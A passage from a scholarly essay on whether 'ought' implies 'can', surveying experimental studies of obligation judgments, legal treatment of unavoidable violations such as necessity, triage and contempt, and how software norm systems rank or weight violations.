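On the dated account, an obligation can end before the agent was supposed to act. Sinnott-Armstrong found this unacceptable in the case of the man at the distant cinema, whose obligation to meet a friend at six would end at five, when he could no longer get there in time. The argument assumes that people cannot escape their obligations simply by making themselves unable to fulfil them. It is persuasive because "ought implies can" seems to reward bad faith. A borrower who didn't want to repay a debt on Friday could gamble away the money on Thursday and then say he was no longer obliged to pay.

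A defender of the principle can reply that the word "escape" is misleading. The man's obligation at four o'clock was to be with his friend at six, and he could fulfil it only by staying within reach. He broke it by going too far away, just as the borrower broke his by gambling. Each is to blame for what he did and owes compensation for it, and the borrower will also owe the money as soon as he has some. This reply fits Cohen's formulation of the principle in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, that if an agent ought to do something at a certain time, then at that time the agent can do it. This formulation leaves open what the agent ought to have done earlier.

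The reply seems adequate about blame, but it is a less natural description of how the friend might feel. When the friend learns at half past five where the man is, he may well think "but he ought to be here at six". Someone who believes the obligation has ended must interpret this thought as a complaint about the man's earlier decision to go to the cinema.

The two sides would give the man nearly the same advice. Both would say that at five he ought to telephone his friend and apologise. If it unexpectedly turned out that he could keep his promise after all, for example because the friend was in the café next door, both would say he ought to keep it. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the obligation had been there all along, while a defender of the principle would say that it had begun again.

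Sinnott-Armstrong proposed that "ought" implies "can" only conversationally. Telling someone that he ought to do something usually suggests that he can, but not always. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, contrast this with the view that the principle is true by definition. On that view, inability rules out an obligation in every context. If the connection is only conversational, people may in some contexts naturally attribute an obligation to someone who cannot fulfil it. The obvious cases to check are those in which the person is to blame for the inability.

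### Experiments on blameless inability

The first large series of experiments was about people who were not to blame. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, recruited adults in the United States online, with about 40 people in each condition. In their first experiment, 80 participants read about Walter, who promises to pick up Brown from the airport. On the day of the flight, he cannot go because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. Participants then chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able".

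In the accident version, 80% chose "obligated but unable", as did 88% in the depression version. Only 32% of those who read about depression agreed that Walter was literally unable to go, so many of them may have thought he could keep his promise. The accident version is better evidence because everyone who read it agreed that he could not.

Another experiment, with 41 participants, has the structure of a conflict of obligations. Jessica is a lifeguard at a remote beach where two swimmers are drowning so far apart that she can save only one. She saves one and the other dies. Of the participants, 93% said she had a duty to rescue both but was unable to. Participants hardly blamed her, with an average rating of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. Buckwalter and Turri found the same contrast when they asked one group about Walter's obligation and another about whether he was blameworthy. In the first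 group, 85% said he was obligated but unable, and in the second, 97% said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggested that "blame implies can" may be a principle of ordinary morality, instead of "ought implies can".

Kurthy and colleagues doubted that participants who chose "obligated but unable" thought the agent was still obligated after becoming unable. In each story the obligation comes first and the inability later, so participants could have chosen that answer as a summary of the whole story while believing that the obligation ended with the accident.

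They tested this by dividing 123 participants into three groups and changing the wording of the answers about Walter. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but unable". This fell to 47.5% when the answers mentioned the inability first. When the choice was between "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5% said that he was obligated. In a second study, 31 people who had chosen "obligated but unable" and agreed that Walter was literally unable to go then had to say whether he was still obligated after the accident. Twenty-three said no. One explained that Walter was obligated "until he became physically unable to do so".

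Four further studies used revised versions of Buckwalter and Turri's stories. Participants first confirmed that the person could not do what was required, then said whether "under these circumstances" the person was still obligated. The results were almost the reverse of the original results.

| Case | Buckwalter and Turri: obligated but unable | Kurthy and colleagues: still obligated |
|---|---|---|
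| Walter after the car accident | 80% | 1 of 127 people |
| Playground worker paralysed before he can remove broken glass | 88% for "duty", 98% for "ought" | 14% |
| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| Man paralysed as he sees a child drowning | 88% | 27% |

Kurthy and colleagues tested whether the words "because he is unable" pushed people towards "not obligated" by removing them for half of the participants who read about the playground worker. Of that half, 84% still chose "not obligated", compared with 88% of the others. Many of those who thought the lifeguard was still obligated explained that she should at least try to save both swimmers. This is compatible with "ought implies can", because she could try.

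The timing explanation fits one of Buckwalter and Turri's results less well. When they described a man whose legs had been paralysed since birth, 95% of participants still said that he ought to save a drowning child but could not. He had never been able to save the child, so he could not have had the obligation at an earlier time. Kurthy and colleagues retested only the version in which the paralysis is sudden.

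Turri, in *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, has since proposed that both sides are partly right, because people use "ought" for two purposes. They use it to describe someone's responsibilities, which can outlast the person's abilities, and to encourage the person to act, which makes no sense if the act is impossible. In his first experiment, 120 participants read about Alex, who has promised to deliver a package by four o'clock. His sister says that he ought to deliver it. Participants tended to agree that she was describing a moral obligation, whether he had too little time to deliver the package (an average rating of 5.08 out of 7) or just enough (4.88). They were much less inclined to think that she was encouraging him when he had too little time (4.33, compared with 5.83 when he had just enough).

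In a second experiment, 118 participants drew bars along a timeline to mark when different statements about Alex were true. In one version, he had to start driving by three to deliver a document by four. On average, the bar for his ability to deliver it ended at about 3:16, the bar for when it was worth encouraging him at about 3:17, and the bar for his responsibility at about 4:09. When he could wait until the last moment and email the document, all three bars ended at around four.

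Turri regards the timeline as a conclusive answer to the objection about timing, since participants showed directly that the responsibility outlasted the ability. The timeline is a better test than the original four answers. But "responsibility" can also mean an assigned task, which doesn't lapse whenever the person can't perform it. Participants may also have extended the bar to four o'clock because that was the deadline in the promise. And the story in the first experiment doesn't explain why Alex hasn't left earlier, so some readers may have thought the delay was his fault.

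### Experiments on blame

In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2016) tested whether fault affects people's judgments about what an agent ought to do. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, and the drive takes thirty minutes. In one version, he leaves on time but his car breaks down. In the other, he decides that he doesn't want to have lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45, too late to arrive by noon. Participants rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that at 11:45 "it is still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon".

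When the car broke down, 68% disagreed with the statement about Adams, but 60% agreed with it when he had deliberately stayed at home. Adams is equally unable to arrive on time in both versions, so the difference seems to come from whether he was at fault. In a later experiment with a different story about deliberate inability, 50% gave answers incompatible with "ought implies can". The 60% and 50% figures are much lower than the ones Buckwalter and Turri reported, but they concern the cases that Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is about, and the statement about Adams specifies a time.

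Even so, the word "still" may not have made people think about 11:45. Cohen describes a follow-up in which the philosopher Michael Hannon gave participants the version where Adams stays at home. This time 70% agreed that he ought to meet Brown. Hannon then offered them two explanations of their view, and they could choose one or neither. The first was that Adams is obligated at 11:45 to do what is now impossible. The second was that he ought to have met Brown, because he should have left earlier. Of those who had agreed, 58% chose the second, so at most about three in ten of all the participants can have meant that the obligation survived.

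Cohen suggests that a wish to blame Adams may have contributed to this confusion. Psychologists have found that people who want to blame someone look for facts that would justify it. Adams could have left at 11:30 and didn't, which is a very good reason to blame him, so participants may have been thinking of that when they agreed with a statement about 11:45. If Cohen is right, they were making the same criticism of Adams that a defender of "ought implies can" would make.

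Chituc and colleagues' second experiment gave them a further reason to think that blame influences these judgments more than ability does. In it, 195 people read about an adviser whose car breaks down on the way to meet his employer on a train. Those who blamed him more tended to agree more that he ought to keep his promise, but judgments about whether he ought to keep it were not linked to judgments about whether he could. Cohen replies that nobody should blame a man whose car breaks down unexpectedly, so participants who did may have misunderstood the story. Kurthy and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the third experiment, looking only at people who agreed that the agent was unable to act. Among them, judgments of obligation were correlated with both blame (0.40) and ability (0.32). The evidence that blame alone explains these judgments is therefore mixed.

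Henne, Chituc and colleagues suggested in a related paper that most people withdraw an "ought" only when the person isn't to blame for the inability. Cohen turns this into a general principle, that people who are to blame for losing the ability to fulfil an obligation still have it, and argues that this can't be right. It would mean that a retired governor who culpably lost the chance to sign a bill twenty years ago is still obliged to sign it today. Cohen's example doesn't count against a narrower principle, that the obligation lasts only until its deadline. Adams would then be obliged to meet Brown until noon, and the governor's obligation would have ended when the time for signing passed. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires only this narrower principle.

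### What these judgments can show

People's judgments are most relevant to the claim that "ought implies can" is true because of what "ought" means. If competent speakers often said that people ought to do what the speakers know to be impossible, this would be some evidence that the word's meaning allows it. Chituc and colleagues had this claim in mind when they described their work as moving towards an "empirical refutation". Cohen answers that truths about meaning need not be obvious. Peter Vranas and Michael Zimmerman, who defend the principle, say in advance that it may be controversial.

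Many philosophers have also relied on the principle because it seems self-evident. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, think the experiments undermine this reason for relying on it but do not show that it is false. In their own, larger study, 1,070 participants read about a passenger who stays seated on a full train when someone with a broken leg gets on. The passenger was either awake or asleep, and was either "you" or a man named Alex. Each participant rated one statement, either that the passenger can give up the seat or that the passenger ought to.

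Participants generally agreed that the passenger ought to give up the seat, even when asleep. But they also tended to agree that the sleeping passenger *could* give it up, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. So the study doesn't clearly show that people think someone ought to act even when they believe that person can't. Because no participant rated both statements, it also can't show that any individual made that judgment.

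The study also found that, when the passenger was asleep, people were more inclined to say that "you" ought to give up the seat than that Alex ought to. Buckwalter and Turri had found a similar effect with the airport story: 89% chose "obligated but unable" when the story was about "you", and 76% when it was about Walter. Whether someone still has an obligation they cannot meet should not depend on who they are. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues conclude that such judgments are too unreliable to refute the principle. By the same reasoning, Kurthy and colleagues' results could not prove it either.

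Some philosophers accept "ought implies can" as a moral principle rather than a claim about the meaning of "ought", for example because they think it is unfair to demand the impossible. A survey could tell them whether other people share their sense of fairness, but not whether those people are right. A survey would not settle Sinnott-Armstrong's argument either. The argument's main premise is about which obligations people can get out of, and its strength depends on whether blaming the man for going to the cinema leaves anything unexplained.

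The experiments are also weaker evidence about Abel than about Adams, who made only one promise. The lifeguard does face a conflict, but participants had to say whether she was obliged to rescue both swimmers, which follows from her separate obligations only if agglomeration holds. Someone who thinks she ought to rescue each swimmer, but rejects agglomeration, could answer no. A closer test would describe Abel's promises to two groups, telling one that he knew he could afford only one loan and the other that his bank had failed. Both groups would say whether he now ought to lend to Baker, whether he ought to lend to Charlie, and whether he would do wrong by lending to only one.

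## Should an unavoidable violation be punished?

Courts sometimes have to decide whether to penalise someone who broke one rule because the only alternative was to break another, even if philosophers disagree about whether that person did wrong. One answer is that there should be no penalty, because the person acted rightly or could not obey both rules. Another is that the rule or the victim requires a penalty anyway. A court could also penalise only an earlier fault that created the conflict, such as Abel's decision to promise the same money twice.

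### The choice of evils

When someone breaks the law to prevent something worse, defence lawyers usually appeal to the choice-of-evils defence, also called necessity. A typical version is the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, which follows the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft criminal code that many American states have used. Defendants must believe that their act is necessary to avoid an imminent harm, and this harm must be greater than the one that the broken law is meant to prevent. The defence fails if another law already covers the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it.

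The official commentary gives the example of someone who drives at night without proper lights to fetch help for a fire. It also extends the defence to killing, as when a ship's crew throws some passengers out of an overloaded boat that would otherwise sink and kill many more. People in this position will probably save the greater number whatever the law says, so the threat of punishment would not deter them. The commentary adds that every life has equal value, so it is right to save more lives.

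The best argument for the defence is that penalties are supposed to discourage the acts they punish, and nobody wants to discourage drivers from fetching help. This argument applies only to justified acts. An excused act also goes unpunished, but because the agent isn't to blame. The difference also affects anyone the act would harm, who under German law must tolerate a justified act but may resist one that is merely excused.

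The choice-of-evils defence ranks harms, so it works only when one harm is greater than the other. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it damages, but on the prevailing view, saving more lives doesn't outweigh taking fewer. A railway worker who diverts a runaway train from a crowded carriage towards a few track workers therefore acts unlawfully, although many German scholars would excuse him.

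### Colliding duties and triage

German lawyers have a separate doctrine for duties that nobody can fulfil together. In the lecture notes *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle*, Hefendehl (2023) gives the example of two patients who arrive at a hospital at the same time when only one ventilator is free. The doctor has a duty to treat each of them, and letting a patient die can be homicide. But a doctor who connects one patient has done all that anyone could, and if the duties are equally important, fulfilling either is enough.

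*The Criminal Treatment Of “Triage” In German Law* treats the doctor as justified and free to choose according to conscience. This is the legal version of the disjunctive answer, because the doctor must save one patient or the other and commits no offence against the one who dies. Some German scholars instead treat the collision of duties as an excuse, which allows that the doctor may have done something wrong. The doctor escapes punishment on either view, so a court can acquit without deciding whether there are genuine dilemmas.

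The law is stricter once a patient is on the ventilator. The same article holds that a doctor may not disconnect that patient to treat someone else, which is called ex-post triage, or keep a ventilator free because another patient may arrive later. A doctor who disconnects a patient breaks a prohibition on killing in order to fulfil a duty to help, and German lawyers generally give the prohibition priority. *Conflicting Duties in Criminal Law* rejects this limit on the doctrine. It defines a collision as a conflict between what Kant called "grounds of obligation", and holds that there can be one whether those grounds require an act or forbid it.

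The ban on ex-post triage can seem arbitrary. If the second patient has a much better chance of surviving but arrives ten minutes after the first, who lives depends on those ten minutes. One defence of the ban is that people already receiving treatment should not have to fear that a doctor will withdraw it whenever a more promising patient comes in. That is a good reason for the ban, but it concerns the security of patients in general and doesn't show that the first patient had a stronger claim to begin with.

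For a few years, Germany had a statute on allocating scarce intensive care. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court ordered the legislature to protect disabled people from discrimination in such shortages, and parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) explains that the section applied when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. Doctors had to choose between patients by their current, short-term chances of survival and could not consider age, disability or frailty. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree, and they could not take a place from a patient who already had one.

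Fourteen specialists challenged the section, and the Court declared it void in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published that November. The majority held that the section restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal legislature had no power to regulate triage. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Court did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable. Its ruling is retroactive, so legally section 5c was never in force.

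The states may now make their own rules, and the duty to protect disabled people remains. Where a state has no such rules, doctors decide within professional standards, according to Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a note by a German law firm. Departing from section 5c can't by itself make them guilty of an offence, but following its old criterion won't protect them if their care was inadequate. The ruling did not change homicide law, so a doctor who disconnects one patient to treat another still risks prosecution. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners asked the states to agree on uniform protection against discrimination.

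### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a court can hold people liable without proof that they meant to break the rule or were careless. Legislatures often use it in areas like food safety and pollution, where fault is hard to prove. It gives businesses a reason to take every precaution, and those that can't comply may choose a different business. A company that sells contaminated meat may have had no way to detect the contamination, but it could have complied by not selling meat.

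This defence of strict liability fails when the person never had such a choice. In *R v Larsonneur* (1933), a French woman went to Ireland after the British authorities told her to leave the United Kingdom. The Irish authorities deported her, and their police took her back and handed her to the British police. An English court convicted her of being in the country without permission. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction and treated how she had returned as irrelevant.

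Larsonneur could not obey the rule while she was in police custody, and convicting people in her position gives nobody a reason to behave differently. The legal scholar David Lanham later argued that she was partly to blame for her situation. If he is right, the objection to punishing her is weaker, but only because of what she did earlier. Her conviction did not depend on any such fault, so she would have been legally guilty even if the police had kidnapped her in Paris.

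Victims may have a claim even when nobody was at fault. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. This seems fair, because the owner had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. But the payment was compensation, not a condemnation of the crew. The victim's claim therefore supports a duty to compensate more clearly than it supports punishment.

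### Dirty hands

The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1973 that some people who act rightly deserve punishment as well as praise. In his best-known example, a politician orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer thought this could be the right decision and still be a moral crime. Philosophers say such a politician has "dirty hands".

This violation is unavoidable in a weaker sense than Larsonneur's. The politician can refuse to order torture, but then the bombs will go off. Walzer's position also differs from the lawyers' choice of evils, because he doesn't think that preventing the explosions makes the torture innocent. He gives several reasons for punishing it. The politician has committed a crime and deserves punishment, punishment reminds everyone that torture is wrong, and severe penalties stop politicians from resorting to torture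 too readily.

De Wijze (2012), in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’*, agrees that the politician should pay but thinks the usual theories of punishment cannot explain why. Deterrence makes little sense if we would want the politician to do the same again. Retribution would punish someone for doing the right thing with the right motive. Punishment that expresses condemnation is also a strange response to someone we want to honour. De Wijze proposes three other reasons:

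- Catharsis: punishment lets politicians atone for what they have done and return to the community in good standing. If they acted in public office, the atonement should be public too.
- The evil suffered: accepting punishment acknowledges that the victim was a human being whom the politician wronged, even if the victim helped to create the emergency.
- Causal responsibility: people can be responsible for terrible things that they did not choose freely or even intend. Oedipus blinded himself after learning that he had killed his father and married his mother, although he had not known who they were.

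De Wijze assumes that an act can be right and still wrong, so his reasons are not meant to persuade those who reject the argument from guilt. But some philosophers who accept the idea of dirty hands also oppose punishment. Neil Levy argues that people are to blame only if they could have avoided blame, so if the politician would have been to blame whatever he did, he is not to blame at all and does not deserve punishment. Levy thinks society should face what happened and compensate the victim, since in a democracy everyone who benefits shares the responsibility. Tamar Meisels thinks that punishing someone who made such a decision carefully and in good faith would be like punishing the innocent.

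De Wijze replies that punishment need not depend on blame. He also asks what compensation a tortured terrorist should receive, whether money, an apology or freedom. The question is hard, but punishing the politician doesn't answer it, because the terrorist might still be owed something afterwards.

His third reason also seems too broad. If causing a terrible event were enough to justify punishment, we could punish Williams's lorry driver for killing a child by accident. Catharsis is a more plausible reason to penalize politicians who want to atone, and de Wijze counts resignation among the suitable penalties, than to penalize those who feel no need for forgiveness. The appeal to the victim is the most persuasive of the three because it explains why private remorse may not be enough. But a public admission of the wrong might be enough, without sending the official to prison.

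De Wijze knows of no place in criminal law for an act that is both justified and punishable. Walzer was troubled that no one was suitable to impose the punishment, and thought that anyone who punished the politician would get their own hands dirty.

### Keeping the defence but punishing its cause

Suppose a camper van's defective muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town, and the driver burns a farmer's field to stop the fire from spreading. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, uses this example to criticise how American states treat people who create their own emergencies. Colorado's choice-of-evils defence applies only if the situation arose "through no conduct of the actor" (*Colorado Revised Statutes Annotated*, reproduced by Law of Self Defense). Read literally, this denies the driver the defence even if he could not have known about the muffler.

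The Model Penal Code takes the driver's fault into account. Under section 3.02(2), which Hawaii has adopted, a person who was reckless or negligent in causing the emergency loses the defence only for offences that require no more than that degree of fault. (Reckless people know they are taking an unjustified risk, while negligent people ought to know it.) If the driver was negligent about the muffler, a court could convict him of negligent burning but not of an offence that requires intention, even though he burned the field on purpose.

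Robinson objects that this rule doesn't make clear what the driver must have been negligent about. The driver might have been careless about having a noisy muffler without having any reason to expect a forest fire, let alone the need to burn a field. The rule also mentions only recklessness and negligence, so on Robinson's reading, someone who started the forest fire deliberately would keep the defence that a careless driver loses.

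Robinson proposes to judge the two acts separately. The driver always keeps his defence for burning the field. The court then asks whether, when he caused the emergency, he intended or foresaw the later burning, or should have foreseen it. If he started the forest fire to have an excuse to burn his enemy's field, he is guilty of intentionally causing the field to burn. If he only knew there was a risk that the field would be burned, he is guilty of causing it recklessly.

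| How the forest fire started | Colorado's rule, read literally | Model Penal Code, as Robinson reads it | Robinson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any fault | No defence for burning the field | Full defence | Full defence and no other penalty |
| Through negligence | No defence | Defence, except for offences that require only negligence | Full defence, but liability for negligently causing the field to burn if he should have foreseen it |
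| On purpose, to get the field burned | No defence | Full defence | Full defence, but liability for intentionally causing the field to burn |

The main advantage of Robinson's proposal is that it gives people who have created a danger a reason to limit it. Once the forest is burning, everyone should want the driver to save the town, however the fire began. If he had no defence, he might leave the town to burn, and the farmer could lawfully stop him from setting fire to the field, even though a neighbour doing the same thing beside him would be acting lawfully. Under the proposal, both may burn the field, and the driver has an added incentive to do so because he may be liable for the destruction of the town if he doesn't.

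Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, reaches a similar conclusion. In his example, Alice hates Ben and blows up a dam so that she will have to flood his farm to save a town. Alexander says that she was right to divert the water, and may even have had a duty to do so, but was culpable when she blew up the dam. He sees no theoretical problem here, because someone can be guilty at one time and innocent at a later one. The dated account of obligations treats Abel the same way.

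One objection is that it is unclear how causing the field to burn could be a crime if burning it was justified. Robinson answers that only the forest fire justified burning the field. Before that fire, there was no reason to damage the field, so the person who started the fire caused the farmer's loss as well as the damage to the forest.

A harder objection is that Robinson would sometimes punish conduct that is otherwise lawful. He imagines someone who sends a violent man a letter falsely claiming to have his stolen watch, hoping to provoke an attack so that he can kill the man in self-defence. Someone might understandably want to punish the sender. But Robinson also considers a member of the Palestine Liberation Organization who enters a public meeting of the Jewish Defense League, a militant group, hoping that the audience will attack him so that he can injure them in self-defence. Anyone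 is entitled to attend the meeting, and the audience has no right to attack him.

Robinson replies that the law often makes ordinary conduct criminal because of the intention behind it, as possessing tools can be part of an attempted burglary. This reply works better for the letter, which is a deliberate deception, than for the meeting. If courts could punish people for going where they are allowed to go, those who face violent opponents might have to prove that they weren't hoping for a fight. Alexander is also more cautious about provocation. He thinks a woman who walks through a park at night with a gun, intending to shoot anyone who tries to rape her, is not culpable for doing so, and only "perhaps" culpable if she hopes for an attack.

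Legislatures have mostly not followed Robinson. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, observes that criminal law usually denies the defence to people who contrived the conditions for it, whereas most theorists would grant the defence and punish the contriving. The theorists' approach seems better in cases like the forest fire, because it punishes the fault without discouraging the act that limits the damage, and it does not punish anyone who was not at fault.

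### An order that Swiss law forbade a company to obey

The US Supreme Court's *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958) concerned a conflict between the laws of two countries. During the Second World War, the American government seized assets worth more than $100 million that it believed belonged to the German chemical firm I. G. Farben. A Swiss holding company sued to recover them, claiming to own them. The government suspected that the company was a front for I. G. Farben and asked to see the records of its Swiss bank. An American court ordered the company to produce the records, but Swiss law made it a crime to disclose many of them. The Swiss authorities also formally confiscated the records but left them at the bank.

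According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), a court-appointed investigator found that the company had tried in good faith to comply and had not conspired with the Swiss government. The company persuaded bank customers to waive secrecy and eventually obtained more than 190,000 documents. It also proposed that a neutral expert inspect the remaining files. The trial court still dismissed the company's claim because it had not produced everything, and an appeals court agreed.

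The Supreme Court first held that the order was valid. If foreign secrecy laws prevented American courts from demanding records, owners could hide assets by using companies in countries with such laws. The company was also well placed to ask its own government for permission, and had already made progress. The Court distinguished this case from one in which the documents no longer existed. The company could have produced the records by committing a crime in Switzerland, so it faced a conflict of obligations more than a physical impossibility.

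The Court held that the company had failed to obey the order. The relevant rule applied to a party that "refuses to obey", and the company argued that it had not refused, because it was unable to comply. The Court rejected this distinction. The company had still not complied, although its good faith and inability affected what a court could do about it.

The Court then overturned the dismissal. It found that the company had not caused its own inability to comply and had no control over what did, and it called fear of criminal prosecution a "weighty excuse". The Court held that a whole claim could not be dismissed for a failure that involved no bad faith or other fault.

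The Court's discussion of earlier cases helps to explain why fault mattered. It had previously allowed courts to rule against parties who refused to produce evidence, because refusing suggested that they had a weak case. Being unable to produce evidence does not suggest this, so dismissing the party's claim would look more like a punishment and would raise doubts under the constitutional rule against taking property without due process.

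The result would have been less certain if the company had deliberately created its own difficulty. The government argued that the company had acquired the assets as part of a scheme to exploit Swiss secrecy, and so had "deliberately courted legal impediments". The Court said this, if true, would have a vital bearing on whether dismissal was justified. The lower courts had not found that the company had done so, but the government was free to try to prove it when the case went back to them.

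Even without fault, the company could not expect to benefit from the missing records. It still had to prove that it was not an enemy under the law, and the trial court might draw unfavourable conclusions about particular events. This seems fair to both sides, since the government would not lose merely because it could not see the documents, and the company could still try to prove its case.

### Inability that a person has created

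Courts face the same question when they hold someone in contempt for disobeying an order. In *United States v. Bryan* (1950), the Supreme Court said that inability to comply is ordinarily a complete defence, but it made an exception for witnesses who are responsible for the documents being unavailable. This agrees with *Rogers* and with the experiments on Adams and his lunch appointment, in which people were more willing to say he still ought to go if he had made himself late.

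But the purpose of the penalty also matters. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt pressures a person to obey now, often by jailing them until they do. In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), the Senate wanted to punish a lawyer who had let clients remove papers that a committee had demanded. The Supreme Court held that it could, even if nobody could undo the damage. The lawyer's earlier act was enough to justify punishment, as it would be under Robinson's proposal.

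Civil contempt is harder to justify when people cannot comply, because pressure cannot make them comply. In *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), the Supreme Court said that jailing people for failing to do what they are powerless to do would make the proceeding purely punitive. Yet if inability always ended civil contempt, debtors would have a reason to put their money out of their own reach.

A federal appeals court faced this problem in *In re Lawrence* (2002). Stephan Lawrence had put about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before losing a much larger claim. When a court ordered him to hand over the money, he said he could not retrieve it. The appeals court rejected this defense because he had created the inability himself, and he stayed in jail. But the court added that he would have to be released if it became clear that jail would never make him comply. Any further punishment would then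 have to be for hiding the money, with a fixed sentence and the protections of a criminal trial.

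## How a penalty could depend on how much was unavoidable

A court or a software system could reduce the penalty for the part of a violation that the agent could not have avoided, instead of choosing between a full penalty and none. To do this, it would need to compare what the agent did with the least bad thing the agent could have done. Computer scientists who design rules, or "norms", for software agents make such comparisons by either ranking the norms by severity or giving each one a number.

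### Ordering norms by severity

In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues prefer ordering norms by severity to giving them numerical scores, because numbers can mislead. Suppose the usual sentence is six months for a robbery and 25 years for a murder. If sentences measured severity, fifty robberies would be as bad as one murder. An ordering ranks murder as worse without specifying by how much. It can also leave two norms unranked relative to each other.

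Their example is a sea patrol made up of a boat, a helicopter and a drone, with these norms:

- The drone must watch a restricted area. If it doesn't, the helicopter must.
- If an unauthorised vessel enters, one of the three must intercept it. If none does, one of them must report it.
- The drone must not reveal its location.

Failing to intercept and failing to report are the most severe violations. Next comes the helicopter's failure to watch the area when the drone isn't watching it. The drone's failure to watch and the disclosure of its location are the least severe. Outcome A is better than outcome B if A meets a norm that B breaks, and breaking that norm is more severe than breaking any norm that only A breaks.

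Suppose a vessel enters when the boat has broken down and the helicopter can watch but not intercept. Having the drone keep watching while someone reports the vessel breaks one norm, the duty to intercept. Having the drone intercept while the helicopter watches breaks two, because the drone stops watching and reveals its location. The severity ordering favours interception, although counting violations would favour the report.

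The method assumes that the norms themselves do not conflict. When circumstances rule out meeting every norm, as they do here, it can still compare the remaining outcomes, but it can't measure how much worse one is than another. Gasparini and colleagues number the outcomes by level, from 1 for full compliance to 15 for breaking every norm. Interception by the drone is at level 3 and the report without interception is at level 6, but these numbers only show the order of the outcomes. A fine of $100 per level would make little sense, because adding a norm to the list could change the levels of outcomes unrelated to it.

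### Giving violations a weight

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give norms numerical weights that can be added. They simulate a cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people who are already speaking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let people be injured (40,000). For each step in which the robot suspends a norm, it adds that norm's weight to its total. Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The robot can't be sure what the person will do, so it chooses the plan with the lowest expected total.

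In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. In another test, there is broken glass on the floor, and the person has a one in eight chance of walking into the room at each step. The penalty for leaving the glass for a single step is at least 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming is still 200, so the robot vacuums the glass despite the damage.

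If the robot can warn the person about the glass, it interrupts a phone call to do so and then leaves the glass on the floor forever. The expected penalty is 103.96, of which 100 is for never cleaning the room. That 100 depends heavily on how much later steps count. If each step counted 0.999 times as much as the one before, the penalty for never cleaning would be 1,000, and the robot should vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. Even if everyone agrees about the weights, this choice affects which available violation is smallest.

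A penalty scheme can also combine weights with an ordering. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) does this in answer set programming, in which a programmer states the rules of a problem and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. An ordinary constraint excludes every solution that breaks it, while a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, and considers lower levels only to choose between solutions that tie.

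In one example, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take her child to hospital. The duty to the child is at a higher level, so no number of missed dinners could outweigh it. If several small duties should together match a larger one, the programmer can put them all at the same level, for example with a weight of 1 for each of three small duties and 3 for the large one. This would help with Max, who would go to a wedding to see both aunts but not to see only one. The inconvenience of going could have a weight of 3 and seeing each aunt a weight of 2, though these weights give the right answer only because someone who already knew it chose them.

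Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on the video game Pac-Man, with an added rule against eating ghosts. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts. Some of these violations were unavoidable by the time they happened, because two edible ghosts can trap Pac-Man between them, but the total doesn't show how many. The rules covered only ghosts one or two steps away, so they could not keep Pac-Man out of a passage where ghosts might trap it several moves later. A violation that was unavoidable when it happened may therefore have been avoidable earlier in the game.

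### Three possible penalties

These methods are for choosing actions or checking a system's design, and basing penalties on them is a further step. Suppose breaking norm A has a weight of 5, breaking norm B has a weight of 3, and an agent has to break at least one. The unavoidable part is 3, because the agent could break only B. An agent who breaks only A exceeds this minimum by 2.

Write v for the cost of what the agent did and m for the unavoidable minimum. The penalty could be:

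- the total, v
- the excess only, v − m
- the total with a discount for the unavoidable part, v − dm, where d is between 0 and 1

The table uses a discount of one half.

| What the agent does | Total | Excess only | Total with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks B | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Breaks A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Breaks both | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

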